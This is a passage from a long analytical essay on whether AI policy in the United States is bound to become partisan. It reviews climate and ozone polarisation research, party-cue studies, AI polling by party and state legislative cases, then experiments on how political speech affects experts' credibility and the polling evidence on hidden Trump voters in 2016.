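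The reply attributes partisan division over AI to rising salience (the attention voters pay to an issue) and to features of American politics that no institute can change. Only two parties can win, so a small party can't join a coalition and bargain for AI rules. Voters choose each party's candidates in primaries, which makes compromise on a well-known issue risky. Once an issue draws wide attention, each party has more to gain from a position that its rival doesn't share, so the author would rather Congress passed AI bills quietly, in the manner of Secret Congress.

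If AI would have divided the parties anyway, the gap between them should widen as AI gets more attention. But a widening gap wouldn't prove this, because partisan behaviour by advocates could also cause one. A better test is whether attention to AI divides the parties even when leaders, companies and advocates behave differently.

### How climate change became partisan

In 1997 Gallup found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42%. The gap had grown by 30 points, 24 of which came from Democrats becoming more convinced. Republican agreement then fell to about 30% by 2010, after Barack Obama and a Democratic Congress had tried to pass a national limit on carbon emissions.

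Most people can't assess climate science, so they look for shortcuts. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how voters rely on party cues, which are signals from their party's leaders about what to think on an issue. Cues can also repel voters from the other party. A Republican who hears a Democratic leader call for climate action may take that as a reason to doubt the problem.

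Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that this kind of backlash made Republicans more sceptical about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used software to track possible causes in news coverage. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula couldn't rule out from the news data that Democrats spoke up because Republicans were already resisting, so they also tested party cues in an experiment on 3,000 Americans, recruited through a website for small paid tasks. The results supported their explanation.

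Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared global warming and evolution, two subjects on which conservatives often reject a scientific consensus. How closely conservatives followed the news was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about global warming, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. This means a political divide can exist without leaders creating it. If opinion on AI comes to resemble opinion on evolution, even perfectly disciplined advocates and politicians might not prevent a split.

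### Companies, party leaders and activists

Many environmentalists blame the split over climate on a campaign by oil companies and the think tanks they funded. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula found little evidence that this campaign directly reached or influenced the public. In their essay for the institute, they add that conservatives overwhelmingly heard warnings about the climate, but from politicians they opposed.

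Counting whom voters heard from understates the companies' role, because a campaign can also reach voters indirectly. Peter Jacques and colleagues examined 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that were sceptical of environmental problems, and linked more than 92% of them to conservative think tanks. A Republican senator who repeats an argument from one of these books gives voters a party cue, even if they have never heard of the think tank behind it.

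The prominence of Democratic leaders, unlike the companies' campaign, explains why voters were divided over climate change even when the presidential candidates agreed. In 2008 both Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, supported a limit on carbon emissions, yet their voters were already 34 points apart. Republicans had spent two years hearing about the climate from Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, whose film on the subject came out in 2006. McCain's position also suggests that his party's later opposition was not yet settled, although primaries soon made dissent harder. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary heavily in 2010.

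Activists' views on other subjects are harder to blame for the partisan gap on climate. The Green New Deal, which combined climate policy with guaranteed jobs and health care, came in 2019, a decade after the gap had opened. Environmentalists had leaned left long before that, but the studies of party cues did not measure how much this put Republicans off.

Evidence about the effect of activists' policy demands is stronger. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the statement when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Licensing AI developers is regulation, so people who propose it may face the same resistance even if they talk only about AI.

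### Why the ozone layer was different

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later Ronald Reagan's administration signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of the chemicals responsible, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. The hole was widely publicised, and some groups that campaigned about it, such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, later campaigned about the climate. So neither publicity nor left-leaning activists are enough to divide the parties.

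The parties were closer together in the 1980s, which may be part of the explanation. But in 2022, when they were much further apart, the Senate extended the same treaty to hydrofluorocarbons by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers wanted the extension because they already made replacements. DuPont, the largest producer of the original chemicals, had likewise expected to sell substitutes for them. Oil companies had no comparable way to profit from a limit on carbon.

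The manufacturers' interests and a popular Republican president's support for the treaty probably mattered most. It also helped that the harm was easy to picture, since a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, and that households could buy a different refrigerator without changing how they lived. The 2022 vote is weaker evidence against the inevitability argument because few voters noticed it.

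AI has some of these advantages. A handful of companies build the most powerful models, so a treaty could cover them fairly easily, and some of their leaders ask for regulation. But a company that must delay its best model has no harmless substitute to sell. And because the companies disagree about the rules, each party can find an ally in the industry.

### What each party's voters think

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center (2025) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. From 2021 Republicans were more likely to be mainly concerned, but their figure fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025 while the Democratic figure kept rising, which left the parties level. A Republican president who favoured rapid development may have reassured his own voters, but that doesn't explain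 why Democrats began growing more worried before he took office.

Later polls covered other aspects of AI. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 University of Massachusetts poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) is about AI's effects, and the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the most recent poll, conducted by the AP-NORC research centre.

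| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew Research Center |
| 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 | Cobb County Courier |
| February–March 2026 | AI's effects are negative | 45% | 38% | 7 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
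| June 2026 | The government should create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Miami Herald |
| September 2026 | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |

The questions differ too much to show a trend, even though the gap seems to grow from one point to 22 in fifteen months. Someone can dislike AI in daily life and still want America to develop it quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that Republicans in the September poll were more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on economic growth and competing with China. Democrats cared more about environmental harm. Any of these concerns could affect an answer about speed without changing how dangerous someone thinks AI is.

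Majorities in both parties are also on the same side, which was no longer true of global warming by 2008. About eight in ten adults think it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. On handling AI, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither to do a good job.

Support for regulation also survives some pressure. In August 2025 CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that respondents found the case against regulation fairly persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required to voluntary review of the most capable models by 65% to 22%, just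 after Trump had ordered voluntary review.

People who agree that AI is worrying may still disagree about what governments should do about workers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. Respondents who expected AI to replace workers favoured policies that would slow or stop job losses, while those who expected it to help workers preferred retraining and education. These beliefs already matched party preferences fairly closely, so a politician could turn them into a partisan dispute.

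### What happens when AI gets a party label

Researchers could test party cues directly by describing the same AI bill to everyone, but telling some people that it came from Trump, others that it came from a leading Democrat, and the rest nothing about its source. The differences in support between the groups would show how much the label matters. Such labels can matter a lot on other subjects. In a 2017 experiment by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, Republicans were more likely to support liberal policies when told that Trump supported them.

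Two recent experiments on AI come close to this test, but neither attaches a politician to a policy. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes one with 2,144 participants, some of whom read that a chatbot had a light or heavy partisan bias. The label made the chatbot less able to talk people out of a misconception. This shows that a party label can damage trust in an AI product, but not whether a Democratic sponsor would turn Republicans against safety testing. The other experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. It asked people to think about their economic or another identity, then to divide $100 among organisations that address different effects of AI. It may show which worries are easiest to make partisan.

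Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters statements about AI without saying who had made them. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes a federal ban on state AI laws. It found that 44% agreed with Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against ordinary workers, while only 35% agreed with David Sacks's statement that America should clear away red tape to help its companies win. Because the survey never named the speakers, it measures how attractive the arguments are before voters know which side they come from. Naming the speakers to half of the sample would also have tested the effect of party cues.

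Company reputation scores offer a rougher test. In the scores Axios (2026) reported in May, OpenAI rated 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a one-point gap in 2024. Anthropic's gap was only one point, even though the Trump administration had attacked the company for months. Either Republican voters ignored their leaders or most of them had not heard about the dispute.

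The second explanation is plausible because many voters still don't know where the parties stand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same, far more agreement than on other issues. Republican voters' support for regulation may therefore be less secure than it looks. It has lasted through an administration that opposed strict rules, but perhaps has not yet been tested by a campaign in which Trump repeatedly tells them that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

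### Divisions inside the parties

For now, politicians from the same party give voters conflicting cues about AI. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, sorts leading figures by party and by their general attitude to AI and the companies behind it.

| | Sceptical of AI or its companies | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, some labour unions | Gavin Newsom, Ritchie Torres, Alex Bores, Reid Hoffman |
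| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | JD Vance, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen |

Attitudes to AI don't reliably predict attitudes to safety rules. Saunders counts Bores as favourable to AI, although Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act. At the other end of the Democratic Party, Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, Reason reported in November 2026. A safety organisation that wants licensing might find Bores easier to work with than someone who wants to stop the technology.

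Data centres divide the Democrats too. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on building them, the first by any state. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez had called for a three-year pause and was touring conservative parts of the state to win support for a stricter law.

Among Republicans, the activist group Humans First has challenged the White House. It describes itself as a grassroots conservative organisation, and its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the movement against government spending that began in 2009. Some people at its protests against data centres held anti-Trump signs. Conservative outlets disowned the group, a source told Axios that nobody in it had any influence in the White House, and critics accused it of being a front for the left. Its left-wing coalition work, which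 Alex McCoy runs, probably made that accusation easier to believe. Advocates can lose standing with their own side when they work across party lines.

Republican officials also disagree. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws, and that the administration told Republicans in Utah it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump's voters in conservative states would punish Republican candidates who put rapid AI development first. But people often tell pollsters they would punish candidates over issues that don't decide their vote, and Saunders notes that AI ranked well below inflation, immigration and health care among voters' priorities.

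How long these divisions last depends partly on whether party leaders or voters drive them. In one account of how American parties changed after the 1960s, leaders took new positions on race and voters followed. Saunders, who has studied the subject since the 1990s, thinks voters contributed at least as much by moving to whichever party matched what they already believed. AI researchers would not have a large role under either account. The next two presidential nominees could divide the country over AI within months if voters follow leaders, but if voters drive the change, the parties will probably divide more slowly, along existing beliefs about regulation, jobs and technology.

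### Where advocates made a difference

The best evidence that advocates matter comes from state legislatures in the period before most voters had an opinion on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed about how to do it, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so these figures are rough.

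In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed a bill on software that helps decide whether to release defendants before trial. It would have required proof that the software was unbiased. At the committee hearing, opponents denied that there was racial bias to correct, so supporters argued instead that nobody should be judged by a system whose workings are secret. The bill narrowly got through the committee. Its supporters then dropped the requirement for proof but kept a right to inspect the software, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

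In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.

In 2021, Colorado's legislature passed a law on AI in insurance pricing, with every Republican opposed. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, insurers testified against it, and no academics testified. The next year, a law restricting facial recognition won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance law. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped, but insurers also had more reason to fight the insurance law, and conservatives who distrust the government have their own objections to facial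 recognition.

These cases are evidence that advocates' behaviour makes a difference. In Idaho the party system stayed the same while the bill and the arguments for it changed. But the bill's supporters gave up its strongest requirement to get agreement. The Illinois and Colorado cases also suggest that mentioning race can lose Republican votes even when it is directly relevant to the AI policy. An AI safety organisation might avoid losing those votes more easily than a civil rights group could, since a rule about testing for cyberattacks doesn't depend on anyone's view of racial discrimination.

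The inevitability argument is more convincing for national opinion, because most voters will never hear of Resolution or Ngo. It is much weaker for bills, because a few legislators can decide the result and advocates help choose the sponsors, witnesses and requirements. Advocates can also influence which politicians become the public face of AI safety. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, an endorsement from a famous Democrat could lose more Republican support than a researcher's posts would.

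Jacobson and colleagues found that agreement became harder as lobbyists grew better organised and legislators moved from general principles to enforceable rules. Advocates for AI safety want enforceable rules, so they can't avoid that difficulty by choosing their words well. They have the best chance of keeping both parties involved if they recruit Republican sponsors before a presidential candidate makes opposition to those rules a test of loyalty.

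## What political speech does to an expert's credibility

The case for restraint used invented numbers to illustrate when a political post loses a field more trust than it gains. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have measured some of the actual values, mostly for climate scientists and scientific journals.

### Endorsing a candidate

The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment conducted the following summer with 4,260 American adults recruited online. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about Nature's new visual design. Everyone then answered questions about the journal, the candidates and scientists in general. Zhang analysed the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

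The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. Researchers often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Trust that | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
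| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All the losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first of the gains among Biden supporters was. The losses also affected behaviour. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for Nature's, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Yet the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

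Under the earlier condition for when a post is worthwhile, these figures make an endorsement look like a very bad choice. If everyone in an audience supports one of the two candidates, the endorsement raises average trust in Nature's knowledge only when at least 89% of them support Biden (0.85 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.89), and few experts who want to influence Congress have an audience that one-sided.

Zhang also asked people beforehand how likely it was that Nature had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This partly supports the view of Winga's reader that audiences guess an expert's politics anyway. But people who had guessed correctly still lost some trust when they saw the endorsement.

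The fall in trust in US scientists directly measures the spillover onto colleagues. It was about 15% as large as the fall in trust in Nature for ratings of knowledge, and 25% as large for ratings of bias, but it affects a great many scientists who did not write the endorsement. The spillover is also the least secure of Zhang's results. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the damage to Nature, but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists in general.

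Newer experiments make the spillover more believable. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journals Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 6,281 people in total, on journals that endorsed candidates in 2020 and 2024. Some participants read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same description with excerpts from its endorsement. According to Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, those who read the excerpts trusted science less as an institution and were more likely to think that scientists' personal values shape their findings. Trust fell among moderates as well as conservatives, and hardly changed among liberals. The invented example assumed that people with no strong opinion about a post would neither gain nor lose trust. If moderates lose trust too, the example overestimated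 how much trust the speaker would keep.

Zhang warns that the spillover may depend on Nature's fame, because people may treat a top journal as representative of all science. Most AI safety institutes are too obscure to be seen that way. The nearest equivalents in AI are probably individuals such as Hinton and Bengio, whose names ControlAI's advisers relied on when they briefed politicians.

### Posting about politics

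An endorsement by a famous journal is very different from a researcher's posts. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) is much closer to the Resolution dispute because it studies such posts. It first examines the Twitter accounts of 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022. About 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

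They then showed 1,704 Americans five profiles of fictional scientists. Each profile gave a research field, a rank, a university, a short Twitter biography and one real tweet. The biography and tweet made the scientist look strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares the ratings with the neutral scientist's.

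| Scientist's posts | All readers | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Politics affected the ratings more than anything else in the profile, including the university. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results.

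Republican readers trusted the strongly Republican scientist less than the neutral one, so strident posts can reduce trust in a speaker even among allies, while moderate posts can raise it slightly. This partly supports Ngo's claim that a right-wing colleague would bring political capital, but only if the colleague is moderate and the audience is mostly Republican, as in a Republican congressman's office rather than a room full of academics. If the percentages are roughly comparable between the two groups, a moderately Republican scientist gains credibility overall only when more than about 86% of readers are Republicans. The threshold is lower for willingness to read an opinion piece. Republicans were 12% more willing to read one by the moderate Republican than by the neutral scientist, and Democrats were 23% less willing, so the gains and losses would balance if about two-thirds of the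 audience were Republican.

The results also bear on Irving's reported assurance that he would have treated equivalent left-wing posts the same way. Democratic readers marked down the strong Republican more than twice as heavily as Republican readers marked down the strong Democrat. If left-leaning recruits also react more strongly than right-leaning ones, an employer guided by their reactions will reject right-wingers even more often than the earlier arithmetic suggested. The comparison is imperfect because the tweets were about different subjects, and one may have been more provocative. People can also think a colleague less credible and still be willing to work with them.

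Alabrese and colleagues assigned research fields at random, so some scientists tweeted about their own subject and others did not. Readers trusted the two groups about equally, which fits poorly with Winga's division between professionals and influencers. The study wasn't designed to test expertise, and a partisan tweet is still partisan when its subject is the writer's own field. But the result suggests that being an expert on AI would do little to protect the credibility of a researcher who attacks a party over AI policy.

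### Arguing for a policy in one's own field

Experts who recommend a policy without mentioning a party seem to lose much less credibility. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post, which ranged from a report of a scientific finding to a call for a particular policy. One of the researchers described the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six versions did no harm to Wilson's credibility or that of other climate scientists. The exception was a post in favour of building more nuclear power stations.

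That exception suggests that readers minded the particular policy more than a scientist recommending one. Wilson could ask for limits on pollution from coal without losing trust. Majorities in both parties favour safety tests for powerful AI models, so an expert who asks for them would probably lose little public trust. A less popular proposal might do more damage. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) mentions another experiment, in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing articles that suggested education campaigns. The gain disappeared when they recommended regulation, as most AI governance proposals do.

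Research findings alone can make an expert less credible to some audiences. In a further test by Alabrese and colleagues, participants read about an economist who had tweeted about new research, which was either economic theory or evidence that certain policies harm migrants' health. Republicans found the second economist 12% less credible than the first. Adding "advocate for equality" to the second economist's biography lowered Republicans' ratings by another 5%. An economist who followed Winga's advice fully would have avoided only the smaller loss.

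AI safety currently has fewer findings of this kind because neither party's voters have a settled view that the evidence could contradict. That could change if the parties divide over AI safety, and staying silent about immigration would then protect AI researchers less than it does now.

### Marches and arrests

Protest seems to damage an expert's credibility more than advocacy does, though researchers disagree about how much. Thürmer and colleagues asked 491 Americans to compare two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave talks and interviews. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent, at 5.44 out of 7 compared with 5.65, and agreed with the two about equally. Even this difference may overstate the effect of attending a rally, because the activist also described their research as closely aligned with their politics, while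 the other scientist claimed to be neutral.

In a second experiment, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested for blocking a railway. Participants rated the credibility of the activist's conclusions at 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for a scientist who taught and organised lectures. They also trusted the activist's whole field less, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 5.5. The damage was greatest among people who already had little trust in science, the people a campaign most needs to persuade.

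Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no such damage in a larger study of 2,856 Americans. Participants read about a protest against oil and gas drilling that a scientist joined, that a scientist supported without joining, or that involved only ordinary citizens. A scientist who joined the protest was as credible as one who only supported it.

Thürmer and colleagues explain the difference by noting that both of those scientists had already taken a side. Dablander and colleagues included no scientist who stayed out of the protest, so they could measure the effect of going from supporting a protest to joining it, but not the effect of getting involved at all. This explanation is convincing for the individual scientist, but less so for trust in environmental scientists as a group. Dablander and colleagues also measured that trust among people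 who read only about ordinary citizens, and it was no lower when a scientist was involved. It therefore remains uncertain whether a scientist who protests reduces trust in other scientists.

Support for drilling also did not fall when a scientist took part in the protest, and support for the activists did not rise. But protests can work in ways that an online questionnaire can't measure, such as by attracting news coverage or recruits.

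*The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists* (Motta 2018) compared survey answers from just before and just after the April 2017 rallies. Liberals came to view scientists more favourably and conservatives less favourably. This was not an experiment, and other news in those weeks could have contributed, so the evidence is weaker than Zhang's. But it shows losses among opponents alongside gains among allies, which the endorsement experiments mostly did not show.

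The organisers had described the march as political but not partisan. Pielke cites a survey of 110 scientists who took part, of whom about 72% were Democrats and one was a Republican. An AI safety organisation whose staff had similar politics would have the same difficulty persuading conservatives that its rally was about AI.

### What people say they want from scientists

Survey results are more mixed than the experimental results. In a Pew Research Center survey of roughly 9,000 American adults, reported by APS News (2024), 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates about scientific issues and 48% wanted them to concentrate on establishing facts. Support for an active role was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans, according to Thürmer and colleagues. They also cite a survey covering many countries in which 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed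 it.

People may also want political decisions to be based on science without wanting scientists to get involved in politics. In German surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times*, the share who thought political decisions should be based on science rose from 56% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020. The first survey was about climate policy and the second about Covid, which may account for some of the rise. The share who agreed that it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics also rose.

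These surveys ask about "policy debates" and "politics" in general, and people can mean different things by those words. Someone who tells Pew that scientists should stick to facts may not object when a particular scientist calls for cleaner power stations. Kotcher's results suggest that many people tolerate a specific example more readily than the general idea.

### How the public sees AI scientists

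There seems to be no published experiment on how talking about party politics affects an AI expert's credibility. The nearest study, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), compares Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It used surveys of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults each. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 in February 2025, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in 2023. People were especially likely to worry that AI scientists' work would have unintended consequences.

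Liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about AI scientists than about climate scientists or scientists in general. On a combined score for qualities such as credibility and freedom from bias, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists, down from 0.48 a year earlier.

This could make political speech more or less damaging to AI experts' credibility than the climate studies suggest. Zhang found that trust fell most among people who had not expected Nature to take sides. If conservatives don't yet think of AI scientists as left-wing, a partisan post could surprise them and reduce their trust more. But AI scientists also have less trust to lose. Most people probably take "AI scientists" to mean people who build AI. A safety researcher who warns about the technology might start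 with more trust, because the public shares many of those worries, or with less, because few people know that such researchers exist.

### Politicians, staff and journalists

AI safety organisations mostly need to persuade a few hundred legislators, officials and advisers, and none of these experiments studied them. The closest group is the 135 journalists from several countries who took a shorter version of Alabrese and colleagues' test. They rated a strongly Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one and were 40% less willing to include the scientist's opinion piece in a newsletter. For a strongly Democratic scientist, credibility fell by 5% and willingness by 2%, both too small to distinguish from chance. But 62% of the journalists were liberals, and the conservatives among them marked the Democrat down by 18% to 28%. Journalists deal with experts professionally, yet they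 seem to react to experts' politics much as other people do.

Legislators may still behave differently from participants in experiments. They work every day with people whose party they know, and they can judge an adviser by whether past advice was useful. A participant knows only a few lines of text about a scientist, so the scientist's politics may influence a participant more than a legislator who has met with the scientist for a year. Or politics may matter more to legislators because, unlike participants, they can lose votes by listening to the wrong adviser.

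Pielke tells a story that supports the second possibility. In the 1980s Frank Press was president of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. Pielke later asked him why the Academy had never studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Press answered that about 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against it. He believed politicians would therefore have dismissed any report as biased, even one by a carefully balanced committee.

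Pielke uses the story to argue that scientific institutions should stay out of partisan fights, though he defends the right of individual scientists to join them. But only individual members had signed. The Academy itself had taken no position, as Kalven's committee would have advised, and by Press's account it lost its influence anyway. The members had also spoken about a technical subject that many of them understood, and Kotcher's experiment suggests that doing so is fairly safe with the public.

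This is one man's recollection, and since the Academy never wrote the report, nobody knows how politicians would have received it. It still suggests a problem for AI safety. Researchers regularly sign open letters about AI, including the 2023 statement on extinction that helped ControlAI in Parliament. Their signatures could make it harder for an institute to present itself as a neutral judge of whether a particular model is dangerous. That matters less for a campaign group than for a research institute that hopes to advise governments.

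### What silence costs

Nearly all the experiments compare an expert who takes a side with one who says nothing political. In real life, silence is often more noticeable. An AI researcher might refuse to answer a journalist's question about a president's use of AI, or say nothing when an employer does something that colleagues find shocking. Participants who read a neutral profile have no reason to suspect that the scientist is hiding an opinion, so their ratings don't show what people think of someone who visibly avoids a question.

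*What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges of the twenty-first century?* argues that scientists might lose as much credibility by failing to speak out when they believe a threat is extreme. This is plausible for AI, since someone who thinks the technology could kill everyone but discusses it only in careful technical language may seem not to believe it. But the argument concerns threats within the scientist's own field, so it gives no reason to speak about unrelated issues such as immigration.

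No one has tested whether a reputation for candour brings the benefits Ngo hopes for. Such a reputation takes years to build, and most of these studies recorded people's reactions within minutes of a single message. Zhang doesn't know how long the loss of trust lasted. A fairer test would follow the same readers for months while one expert criticised both parties, another criticised only one, and a third discussed only AI. It would also have to measure whether readers believed each expert's warnings about AI, because people can distrust a source without rejecting what it tells them. Trump supporters who had read about Nature's endorsement were not significantly less likely to accept the scientific consensus on climate change, even when Zhang attributed the statement about it to Nature.

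Experts may be more afraid of speaking about politics than they need to be. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists from around the world to guess how much trust a scientist loses by expressing political opinions on social media. Their average guess was 30%, but the measured loss was about 17%. Many also said they hesitated to share political opinions, especially on subjects outside their field. If AI researchers misjudge the penalty in the same way, some are staying silent to avoid a loss little more than half what they expect.

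## What taboos cost a field of research

Ngo claims that taboos do more harm than most people expect, and gives as an example the populist upheavals that surprised intellectuals. The 2016 American election is a good test of this because pollsters surveyed thousands of voters beforehand and investigated their own mistakes afterwards.

A taboo could have caused the surprise in two ways. Voters may have hidden their support for Donald Trump, which would be preference falsification. Or they may have said openly what they wanted, but people in universities and newsrooms failed to take it seriously. Researchers have tested the first explanation much more thoroughly than the second.

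### Hidden Trump voters

A committee of the American pollsters' professional association spent months studying the 2016 election polls and reported that the national polls had done well (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*). They gave Hillary Clinton a lead of about three points, and she won the popular vote by two. State polls did worse, especially in Wisconsin, where they overstated Clinton's margin by an average of 6.5 points.

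The committee found good evidence for two causes. Many voters decided late. In Wisconsin, 14% chose in the final week, and they preferred Trump by 59% to 30%. Many state pollsters also failed to correct for the higher survey response rate of university graduates, who leaned towards Clinton.

In *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, Coppock (2017) looked for people who hid their support for Trump by using a list experiment, which lets people reveal something embarrassing without admitting to it. Half of his 5,290 participants saw three votes they might cast, such as one to ban assault weapons, and said how many they would cast but not which. The other half saw the same list with a vote for Trump added. Their average was 0.296 higher, which implies that 29.6% would vote for Trump. That is lower than the 32.5% who said so when asked directly, whereas secret supporters should have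 made it higher.

The gap between the two figures has a standard error of 3.3 points, according to the correction in *Errata on Coppock (2017)*, so the experiment was too small to rule out hidden support from about 3% of adults. Even support on that scale could matter in a close election, since Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by less than one point each.

Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls* (2017). They used two national polls from October 2016 in which about 20% of people named neither Trump nor Clinton. They asked everyone which of the two was more truthful, and counted the answer as a vote.

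| Test | What hidden voters would cause | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare telephone interviewers with online polls in closely fought states | Interviewers understate Trump's margin by more | By less: 1.6 points against 3.2 | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Compare Trump with Republican Senate candidates in late telephone polls | Trump beats his polls by more than they do | Almost no difference: 1.4 points against 1.3 | Kennedy and colleagues |
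| List experiment, September | List figure above the direct figure | Below it: 29.6% against 32.5% | Coppock |
| Compare Trump with Senate candidates in October polls from 14 states | Trump beats his polls by more than they do | He did in 10 states | Enns and colleagues |
| Count the candidate whom people find more truthful, October | Trump's share rises | It rose to within a point of his final share | Enns and colleagues |

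The results conflict less than they seem to, because Enns and colleagues used earlier polls than the committee did. Some people may have kept quiet about leaning towards Trump in early October and said so by November. But Enns and colleagues concede that these people may have been undecided, and someone who finds Trump more truthful but hasn't chosen a candidate isn't hiding anything.

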